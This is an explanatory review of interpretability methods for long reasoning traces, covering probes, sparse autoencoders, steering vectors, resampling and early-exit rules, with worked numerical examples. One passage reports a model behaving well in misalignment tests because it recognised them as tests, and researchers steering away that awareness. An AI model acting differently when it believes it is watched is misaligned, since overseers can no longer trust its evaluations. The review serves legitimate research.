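# Interpretability methods for long reasoning traces and reasoning-trained models

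## What makes a long reasoning trace hard to interpret?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that looks for this explanation in the network's internal computations. Neel Nanda, who runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers can see every number inside the network but do not know what the numbers mean.

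Most interpretability tools explain a single next-word prediction. Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of thousands of predictions, each of which takes the earlier ones as input. Explaining one step, or even every step separately, may not explain the whole.

### How a transformer generates text

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a digit. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers. Training sets the network's parameters, numbers that then stay the same for every text, and the network computes new intermediate numerical results, called activations, for each text.

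For each token the model first looks up a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position, and it then goes up through the layers (48 of them in DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that will come up often). Each layer makes two additions to the stream, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward block, or MLP:

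h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward block uses only its own position. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this property central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions.

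An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at all positions so far, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model stores them in the key-value cache, and each new token adds one key-value pair per head.

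After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. One token is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, and a cut-off called top-p excludes the least likely ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.6 and kept the most likely tokens up to 95% of the total probability. The drawn token is added to the text and the model runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end. Each run through the layers to predict one token is called a forward pass.

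### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning-trained models use this same machinery with different parameters. Usually, a model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Distillation, which takes less compute, trains a smaller model to imitate traces from a larger one. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly require the reasoning to describe the computation that produced that answer.

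The visible result is length. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, report the following averages for Qwen3-4B, a small model by current standards:

| Problem set | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 198 | 17,790 |
| AIME 2026 | 148 | 16,642 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 127 | 18,189 |
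| MATH | 94 | 5,281 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, medium (programming) | 557 | 11,088 |

On AIME 2025, the model generates about ninety tokens for each token of the question. Harder problems tend to get longer traces, but not reliably. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model generated more than 900 tokens for 2 + 3.

### The tools, and what each tells about one pass

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether some property can be read off an activation. Researchers collect activations h from cases where they know the property, for instance whether a calculation is correct, and fit a vector w and a number b so that

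p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

comes out near 1 when the property holds and near 0 when it does not. This is the linear probe, the commonest kind. High accuracy on new cases shows that the information is present in the activation. Whether the model uses it is another matter.

A probe needs a property to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) serve the researcher who does not have one and wants to know which concepts a given activation contains. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

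z = ReLU(E h + b), ĥ = D z + c

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, or features, and z records how active each feature is. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity, so that most entries of z end up at zero. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods, such as probes, when his team already knew which concept it was looking for.

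A transcoder describes the step that produces a vector, whereas an SAE describes the vector itself. The transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output using sparse features, which shows what the block does to its input. If researchers replace all the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, they can calculate, for one text, how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the predicted token. An attribution graph maps these contributions to show how the model arrived at that token. The method holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so it does not explain why the model attended to some tokens more than others. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence for the graphs' fidelity comes from short sequences.

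Researchers use steering vectors to test whether a direction in a model's activations controls a behaviour. They usually take the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then add it to or subtract it from the residual stream during generation. Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved impeccably in misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers made the tests informative again by subtracting the difference between activations for "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user".

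Activation patching tests whether a specific activation affects the output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, say 17 × 6 and 17 × 7, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that activation at that position helped to cause the result. The logit lens passes an intermediate activation straight to the output layer to show which words are already likely, and so at which layer a prediction forms.

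### Five difficulties on one short trace

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Branches*, a set of slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, list five reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, non-differentiability, and the choice of a unit of analysis. A toy case is enough to see all five. Suppose that someone asks a model for 17 × 6 + 8, and it generates this:

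1. I need 17 times 6, and then I add 8.
2. 17 times 6 is 92.
3. 92 plus 8 is 100.
4. Wait, 10 times 6 is 60 and 7 times 6 is 42, so 17 times 6 is 102.
5. 102 plus 8 is 110.

The first difficulty is serial depth, the number of computations that must run one after another. A good attribution graph for the "110" in line 5 would lead back to "102" and "8" in the text before it. That is correct but not very useful, because it doesn't show how the model got 102. That happened in earlier passes, which themselves ran on text from passes before them. A single pass through R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is 48 layers deep, and the traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected from it averaged 4,208 tokens, so the full chain can be about 200,000 layer computations long. They conclude that the single-pass framework is "too fine-grained" for models that consume their own output. Barez and colleagues make a similar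 complaint about circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network behind a behaviour. They say that most current methods find the computation behind one specific token, and that summarising a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains an open problem.

Randomness in sampling also makes a trace hard to interpret. Suppose that after line 3 the model gave "Wait" a probability of 0.30 and "So", as in "So the answer is 100", a probability of 0.70. The same model on the same question would then continue towards the wrong answer in about seven runs out of ten, and a careful account of the trace above would describe only the less common case. A single forward pass doesn't have this problem, because the same text always gives the same probabilities. In the paper behind the slides, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) object that most interpretability methods either ignore the spread of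 possible traces or average over a handful of runs, which they consider too few for causal claims.

Discreteness is a separate problem that arises at the same point. Just before line 4, the model held a vector of thousands of numbers, and the draw replaced it with a single vocabulary entry in the text. Quite different vectors can lead to the same "Wait", and nearly identical ones can lead to different words, which makes the effect of an intervention hard to describe. Suppose a steering vector raises the probability of "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.35. With the same random numbers as before, about 95 runs in 100 would draw the same word at that point, and the other five would draw a different word and continue differently from there. Calling this a "five-point increase" summarizes the hundred runs fairly but is a poor description of what happens in any single run.

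The fourth difficulty is that gradients, which many attribution methods rely on, stop working at a sampled token. A gradient measures how much an output changes per tiny change in some internal value. Gradients work within a forward pass because the chain rule carries the derivative from layer to layer. They are attractive because they take little compute. Barez and colleagues describe one method, edge attribution patching, that scores every connection in a network with two forward passes and one backward pass, while the direct method needs a pass for each connection.

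To see why, look at how the software makes the draw. It picks a random number u between 0 and 1. Let "So" own the stretch from 0 to 0.70 and "Wait" the stretch from 0.70 to 1, and let u be 0.82. The token is "Wait", and the next pass begins from e, the fixed vector that the model looks up for "Wait". Now nudge an earlier activation h so that "So" rises to 0.71. The number 0.82 still falls in the stretch for "Wait", so the next pass begins from exactly the same e. Hence ∂e/∂h = 0, and along this route

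∂(answer)/∂h = ∂(answer)/∂e · ∂e/∂h = 0,

however large the first factor is. Only when the boundary moves past 0.82 does anything happen, and then e jumps to the vector for "So", at which point there is no derivative at all. The gradient through the token is zero or undefined, even though the choice between these two words may well have settled the answer. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the likeliest token, removes the randomness but not the jump. SAE training meets the same obstacle in miniature: the natural measure of sparsity is a count of active features, but a count has zero derivative almost everywhere, and so the standard SAE penalises the sum of their activity.

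Gradients do still flow through attention. The activations in line 5 depend smoothly on the keys and values stored during line 4, so a gradient over a finished trace means something, provided one remembers that it takes the wording as given. There is also a way around the jump, which is to differentiate an average over runs. Write V(Wait) and V(So) for the chance of a correct answer after each word. The overall chance is then

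p(Wait) · V(Wait) + p(So) · V(So),

and this changes smoothly with the probabilities. But somebody has to find the two values of V, and in practice that means generating many continuations after each word and counting, which is a much larger bill than one backward pass.

The last difficulty is choosing the unit of analysis. Forward passes produce tokens, so interpretability tools apply most naturally to tokens, but a token is often too small to carry a step of reasoning. In many models "102" is three tokens, and the middle "0" explains nothing. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), a paper on visualising model reasoning, calls this mismatch the "token-thought gap". The whole trace is the right unit for measuring how often the model reaches 110, but it can't show where the outcome changed. Bogdan and colleagues use sentences, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to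 combine several steps. The traces in their study averaged 144.2 sentences of roughly 29 tokens each, and they sorted the sentences into eight functions, including planning, recalling facts, computing and managing uncertainty. This is a reasonable compromise, but some sentences serve more than one function. Line 4 above begins by going back on an earlier result and ends as plain computation, yet it can have only one label.

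### What the text and the randomness offer in return

The intermediate steps of a reasoning trace are mostly readable prose, whereas those of a forward pass are unlabelled vectors. The prose is also part of the computation, because the text so far and the parameters together determine the probabilities for the next token. A researcher can cut the toy trace after line 3, change a number and let the model continue. Macar and colleagues compare the role of the chain of thought in a reasoning model to that of activations in a forward pass.

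Nanda used the same analogy in *I'm very excited about our vision for "mech interp" of CoT* (2025), a social media post, then warned, "Don't just read it". The warning makes sense because a sentence can affect what comes after it without describing what happened inside the network. Macar and colleagues distinguish these two properties. In the toy trace, "Wait" may lead to the correction even if nothing in the earlier activations amounted to noticing a mistake.

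The same post identifies resampling as the crucial method, and this method makes use of randomness that is otherwise a nuisance. To test a step inside a single forward pass, a researcher has to insert an altered activation, which the model might never produce on its own. Resampling a trace gives alternatives that the model does produce. If a researcher restarts the trace a hundred times from the end of line 3, some continuations will open with "Wait" and others will not. The text up to that point is identical and only the random draw determines the next word, so the comparison has the form of a randomised trial. It requires neither gradients nor access to the network's internals.

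Rerunning a model is informative only if its output varies. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for one of their studies because its answers varied considerably between runs, and they say their approach depends on this. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems to find ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They also excluded the part of each trace after the point where more than 98% of reruns gave the same answer. If a model writes "Wait" at line 4 every time, rerunning it will not show what would have happened otherwise, so the researcher must either edit the text by hand or examine the activations.

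## What can probes read from a model as it reasons?

In the toy trace for 17 × 6 + 8, the model reached 100, wrote "Wait" and ended at 110. If the model's activations differ between right and wrong answers, a probe can score each answer for correctness as it appears, and software can stop the model at the first high score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*.

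### Scoring each answer along the way

They split every trace into paragraphs at its blank lines and began a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used a second language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract each chunk's answer and compare it with the correct one. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. In the toy trace, lines 1 to 3 would form one chunk, with the answer 100 and the label "wrong", and lines 4 and 5 would form another, with the answer 110 and the label "right".

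The probe receives one vector per chunk, the last layer's activation at the chunk's last token. Zhang and colleagues tried linear probes and probes with one hidden layer of 16 or 32 units. Their search over settings ended with a linear probe in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, so a hidden layer is usually unnecessary.

The models were QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH and AIME (competition mathematics) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles), with at most 1,000 training problems from each.

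Accuracy is a poor guide when most answers are right, so the paper also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Stopping early also requires calibration: of the answers that score 0.9, about 90% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by score and averages the gaps, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b:

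ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share right in bin b − average score in bin b|

| Model | MATH: training answers that were right | MATH: probe accuracy | MATH: ECE | AIME: probe accuracy | AIME: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 84% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.14 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80% | 87% | 0.03 | 78% | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77% | 80% | 0.03 | 85% | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84% | 89% | 0.06 | 91% | 0.13 |
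| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 83% | 89% | 0.07 | 75% | 0.10 |

The probe's 80% accuracy on MATH answers from R1-Distill-Llama-8B is weak evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, because labeling every answer right would score about 77%. Its AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence. On AIME, where that model is mostly wrong, the probe was 85% accurate, but only 37% of the answers it classified as right were right. The best AIME result, an AUROC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, comes from only 104 answers to 25 problems.

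Probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.83. On AIME they still ranked answers passably (0.69 and 0.76), but their calibration error rose to 0.25 and 0.28, which would make a fixed stopping threshold unsafe there. A GSM8K probe performed close to chance on the logic puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without reasoning training, and this probe did much worse. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But part of the gap may be due to the probe having less training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

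Probes can detect the signal before the model gives its answer. Zhang and colleagues read activations at the ends of earlier paragraphs and compared probe accuracy with its peak of 79%. Accuracy was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a chunk, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower at 95%.

### Stopping when the score is high

For the stopping test, they cut each of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on MATH at the first answer whose probe score passed a threshold. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8, which used a similar number of tokens.

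Probes with other targets have also saved tokens. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts which option DeepSeek-R1 will finally choose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and exiting at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares a probe's exits with cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, between 50% and 95%. The fixed cut lost more accuracy than the probe on every out-of-distribution dataset, and most on AIME 2025. The fixed cut is a fair control, but it can't be used in practice because a trace's total length is unknown while the model is still writing it. A plain token budget can be used, and *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses calibration data to choose between a budget and a classifier based on the model's provisional answers.

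An exit rule can also stop a model before it corrects a mistake. This would have happened in the toy trace if the probe had scored the 100 at 0.9. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which perturbs activations to test whether a decision is stable, warns of this risk and advises against using its exit rule to verify correctness.

### Which positions to read

Zhang and colleagues could easily choose a position to probe because an answer has an end, but their labels cover only answers that the model states. *BLADE* (2026) labels a point in the trace by forcing the model to answer from there several times, and keeps the point only if all the outcomes agree. Its probe reads several layers.

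A probe that reads answer positions may also learn how answers are usually phrased. *DyCon* (2026) trained a small recurrent network on the activations of successive steps to detect whether the model had already reached the correct solution. The network was accurate and saved many tokens, but it had often learned to recognise phrases such as "Final answer" and "In conclusion", which tend to come after the model has solved the problem.

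Some properties, such as a passing remark about cheating, can appear anywhere in a trace. The probe then has to combine thousands of positions into one score, which researchers call pooling. Let sᵢ = w · hᵢ be a linear probe's score at position i of N. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines the common options:

| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_N |
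| Mean | (1/N) Σ sᵢ |
| Maximum | the largest sᵢ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average over any T neighbouring positions |
| Attention | Σ αᵢ (v · hᵢ), where the weights α are the softmax of q · hᵢ |

Last-token pooling relies on the model carrying the information forward to the end. Mean pooling loses short signals. If a 30-token sentence scores 5 at each position in a trace of 4,208 tokens and everything else scores 0, the mean is 0.04. But scoring every token before averaging also produces a heat map of the text, a practical advantage that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses.

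Taking the maximum token score would catch that sentence, but it also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. Suppose that one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the alarm threshold, independently of the others. A text of 100 tokens then raises a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a trace of 10,000 tokens does so about 63% of the time. Rolling means help because a single high-scoring token is no longer enough to trigger the alarm.

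Attention pooling weights tokens using a trained vector q, but its softmax weights must sum to one, so a high-scoring token's share shrinks as the context grows. If one token's q · h is 5 higher than every other token's, its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times each of theirs. That gives it 60% of the total weight among 100 other tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this dilution and also finds that attention probes trigger too often on long contexts. It proposes either taking the single highest-scoring token per attention head, or applying attention within windows of ten tokens and taking the maximum over windows. Averaging also discards information about how activations vary together, which a covariance probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) keeps.

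### A probe that only spots hard questions

A probe can predict whether an answer is correct without detecting anything about the reasoning. Answers are wrong more often when the trace is long, the question is hard, or the model gave the answer's tokens low probability, and activations carry information about all three.

Suppose a model answers ten easy and ten hard questions ten times each. A probe detects only the type of question, so it scores every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.3.

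| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 hard | 30 | 70 | 0.3 |

With a cut-off of 0.5 the probe is correct on 90 + 70 of 200 answers, or 80%. Its calibration is perfect, because 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right and 30% of those with 0.3. For the AUROC, pair each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, lower in 30 × 10 = 300, and the other 3,000 are ties, which count half:

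AUROC = (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81

Zhang and colleagues report roughly these figures for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Yet this probe would do no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It might still beat a rule that stops after a fixed number of answers, because it would stop early on easy questions and let the model continue on hard ones. Being well calibrated and beating that rule therefore don't show that a probe tracks the reasoning.

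Kirin (2026) tested for this problem in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The preprint has one author and studies one small model, Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times per token. But the study's controls are unusually thorough. In an early experiment on GSM8K, a probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.745, while length features alone reached 0.69 and length with token confidence reached 0.73. Part of the simple predictors' success was an artefact of a 224-token limit, which cut off many answers that were then counted as wrong. When Kirin reran the protocol on 600 other problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under that limit, while with 448 tokens 94.2% of the readable answers were correct.

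Kirin also found that reading activations just before the final-answer line is too late to count as prediction, because 56% of the readable answers to synthetic logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The main test therefore uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that have already stated a conclusion. On the first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758 and token confidence scored 0.515, which looks like a large advantage for the activations.

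A second set of 1,164 questions had six facts about each question in the baseline, including its length and the depth of proof it needed. The results were:

| Predictor, 48 tokens into the reasoning | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence alone | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 |
| Activations alone | 0.683 |
| All together | 0.734 |

The activations add 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on how ties are broken when the questions are split for cross-validation; it did in 16 of 31 random orders.

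Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for question difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline, so the activations held some information about the particular attempt. That information seems to have much to do with how quickly the model answered, since the probe scored 76% on pairs where the wrong answer came sooner and 52%, no better than chance, on the rest. Classifiers that read the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe on these within-question comparisons. On GSM8K the probe favoured the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs, and on a sister model in 57% of 102, neither clearly different from chance. The evidence therefore supports a within-question signal on only one task and one model, and other settings would need the same test.

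### Finding the step where a trace went wrong

A score for a whole reasoning attempt does not show where the attempt failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where attempts failed, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They cut traces into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled new continuations from many of the cuts, usually 8 or 16 per cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates V(t), the chance of success after step t.

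The model may recover from a low V(t), so they compute V*(t), the highest value of V from step t onward, and look for the first step where V* is 0.1 or less. If V is 0.6, 0.5, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05, 0 over steps 0 to 5, then V* is 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0. The trace became unrecoverable at step 4, although V first fell below 0.1 at step 2. Traces with such a step partway through are one kind of failure. In a second kind, a "capability gap", V* is already 0.1 or less before any reasoning. In a third, a "near miss", V* stays above 0.1 to the end even though the answer is wrong.

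Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of labels: whether the final answer was right, the resampled success rates, and the location of the losing step. The probe trained on final answers reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model checks or backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had required in advance.

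The probe also missed some kinds of wrong trace more often than others. On the 8B model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong traces with a losing step and to 47% of the near misses, so a monitor that flagged only lower scores would overlook most of the traces in which one step caused the failure. This probe tended to score traces with a losing step above near misses, while another probe, which read the same activations but was trained on success rates for wrong traces, ranked them in the opposite order. The ranking of failures evidently depends on how the probe is built, though the labels may not be the only reason, since the two probes also differed in other parts of their design.

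Probes for locating the step were compared with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L. The rule always predicts step f · (L − 1), rounded, with f fitted on other problems. If f is 0.75 and the trace has 21 steps, it predicts step 15. On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the rule's prediction was within two steps of the target 46.9% of the time. The probe trained on the step itself averaged 46.3% and scored below the rule in all ten runs. Averaging five such probes gained 2.6 points over the rule under one training setting but showed no clear gain under another. On the 8B model, a probe trained on success rates scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

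Better probes might succeed where these failed, for two reasons. First, a padding error shifted the positions that the probes read, so for about half the traces the activation meant for the last step came from an earlier one. Second, the labels are noisy, because 8 or 16 continuations give only a rough estimate of V. Subhnil and colleagues think the noise matters more. Resampling remains the dependable way to find the step, though it takes far more compute than a probe. A search that resampled at an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases, although the search used the same success rates that defined the correct step.

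### Deciding before reasoning starts

A model would save the most computation by not reasoning at all on questions that don't need it. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, asked whether early-exit methods can decide at the outset whether to reason. To make a model skip its reasoning, they put a ready-made thought in the prompt, such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", followed by the marker that closes the reasoning. A probe like that of Zhang and colleagues reads the activation at that point and predicts whether a direct answer would be right. If the probe's score is too low, the model reasons as usual.

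Tan and colleagues compared nine approaches, including always reasoning and never reasoning, on three R1-Distill-Qwen models. On MATH-500, the 7B model got 93.0% right with 4,100 tokens per problem when it always reasoned, and 78.0% with 781 tokens when it never did. The probe sent only 8.4% of the problems straight to an answer, so its results stayed close to those of always reasoning, at 92.2% with 3,950 tokens. Even these results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers picked the best threshold by hand for each case.

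Calibration suffered most. The probe's error on AIME 2025 was 0.45 for the 1.5B model and 0.40 for the 7B, while Zhang and colleagues had measured 0.14 and 0.09 by reading actual answers to AIME problems. Methods that used activations or output probabilities generally did better than asking a model in words whether it needed to reason, but none was best across datasets and models, and on the 7B model even the probe sometimes did worse than random choice. Whether a model needs to reason is a separate question from whether its activations already encode how long a trace will be.

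With the 32B model, neither approach was much better than the other. On AIME 2025, the ready-made thought led to longer outputs than normal reasoning (13,933 tokens against 11,155). Tan and colleagues suspect that the model resumes reasoning after the marker that should have ended it.

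## Can backtracking, checking and doubt be steered?

A probe shows that an activation carries some information about the reasoning, but a researcher has to change the activation to find out whether it affects what the model writes next. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this for four behaviours: backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on an example, and adding knowledge from memory.

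### From labelled passages to a vector

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks for the study in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning and lateral thinking. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen-1.5B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B) answered them, always choosing the most likely next token and generating at most 1,000 tokens per task. GPT-4o then divided each trace into passages and labelled them by behaviour. The labels included restating the task and ordinary deduction, but Venhoff and colleagues didn't try to steer these two because both make up a similar share of answers from models without reasoning training.

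For each passage, they averaged the activations at the token just before it and at the passage's own tokens, up to ten. The token before the passage matters because that is where the model either begins the behaviour or doesn't. The steering vector for behaviour c at a given layer is a difference of means:

u_c = (1/|D_c|) Σ ā_c(p) − (1/|D|) Σ a(p)

The first sum runs over the traces D_c that contain the behaviour, and ā_c(p) is the average activation over the passages in trace p that show it. The second sum runs over all traces D and gives the overall mean. The vector is then rescaled to the length of the mean activation at that layer.

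Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the backtracking passages in two traces averaged (5, 4) and (6, 6). The mean for backtracking is then (5.5, 5). If the overall mean is (4, 3), the difference is (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. The overall mean has length 5, so rescaling the difference to that length doubles it to (3, 4). During generation, adding this vector changes an activation of (4, 1) to (7, 5), and subtracting it gives (1, −3).

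This gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose between them, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much each would change the next-token prediction L, using the gradient at the token before a passage:

ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂h

With u = (3, 4) and a gradient of (0.02, 0.01), the estimate is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. At a layer where the gradient is (0.04, −0.03), the two parts cancel, so the vector should have no effect. The text stays fixed in this calculation, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through a sampled token. The researchers chose the layer with the largest average effect, but ignored early layers where the vectors mostly resembled the embeddings of particular words. For backtracking, they used layer 12 in Llama-8B, 17 in Qwen-1.5B and 29 in Qwen-14B.

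### The test on 50 new tasks

Adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing raised the share of tokens with that label, and subtracting it lowered the share, in some cases to almost nothing. The effects had the same direction in all three models. The paper shows their sizes only in charts, without giving numbers. In one example, Qwen-14B was asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the knowledge vector added, it began by listing the deck's four suits, which it never did in its original trace.

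Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions. Venhoff and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The exception was a moderate similarity between the uncertainty and backtracking vectors, which makes sense because models often express doubt just before they change approach. Adding either vector therefore also moves the activation somewhat in the other's direction. The confidence vectors in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), which come from an unsupervised dictionary, likewise changed reflection and backtracking together.

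The study did not report whether steering made answers more or less accurate. Because of the 1,000-token limit, it also tested only the early part of what can be a much longer trace. GPT-4o supplied the labels for building the vectors, and Venhoff and colleagues say it sometimes mislabelled passages. If GPT-4o treats every "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only makes the model write "Wait" more often will look like a success.

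Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested that last possibility by using the logit lens to see whether backtracking vectors directly favoured words such as "Wait". Vectors from later layers did, but these were less effective at steering. Vectors computed from the base model, before any reasoning training, did not favour such words and still made the reasoning model backtrack, so the effect isn't just a push towards one word. Ward and colleagues also looked into whether the vector represents something like uncertainty, but their results were inconclusive.

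### Causing a behaviour in an unusual way

A steering vector can produce backtracking even if the model normally backtracks for some other reason. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors raise this concern because they have the same magnitude as the mean activation, which may be far larger than the change in activation when the model backtracks unprompted.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the size of mean steering vectors with that of natural changes in activations, using two combinations of model and task. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They achieved 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of replacing the activations at all remaining layers. Vectors of natural size had almost no effect. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*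 (2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model in an internal state that no prompt could produce exactly, though some prompt might still produce a state close to it.

There may also be more than one direction that works. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied the moments when a model has just proposed an answer and could stop. Three 32-billion-parameter models proposed between about 6 and 10 answers per trace on average, although 84% to 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. From these moments the researchers built two vectors:

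- The commitment vector is the mean activation at final proposals minus the mean at earlier ones.
- The confidence vector comes from interrupting the model after each proposal with "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and subtracting the mean activation for low ratings from the mean for high ones.

In Qwen3-32B, subtracting the confidence vector raised the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But" or similar by 0.42, and adding it lowered the probability by 0.22. The commitment vector had nearly the same effects, 0.40 and 0.24, so measuring backtracking alone would not distinguish the two. But the vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 across the three models. Subtracting the confidence vector also lowered the model's stated confidence by 3.3 points out of 9, compared with 0.6 for the commitment vector.

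Cheng and colleagues also checked whether unsteered activations align with the confidence vector when a model settles on an answer. The two were correlated in Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3 32B, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.49. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the correlation was zero, although the vector steered backtracking at least as strongly as in the other two models, and the model's activations did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word. The researchers therefore don't claim that models naturally use the direction as much as steering does.

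### Doubt and accuracy

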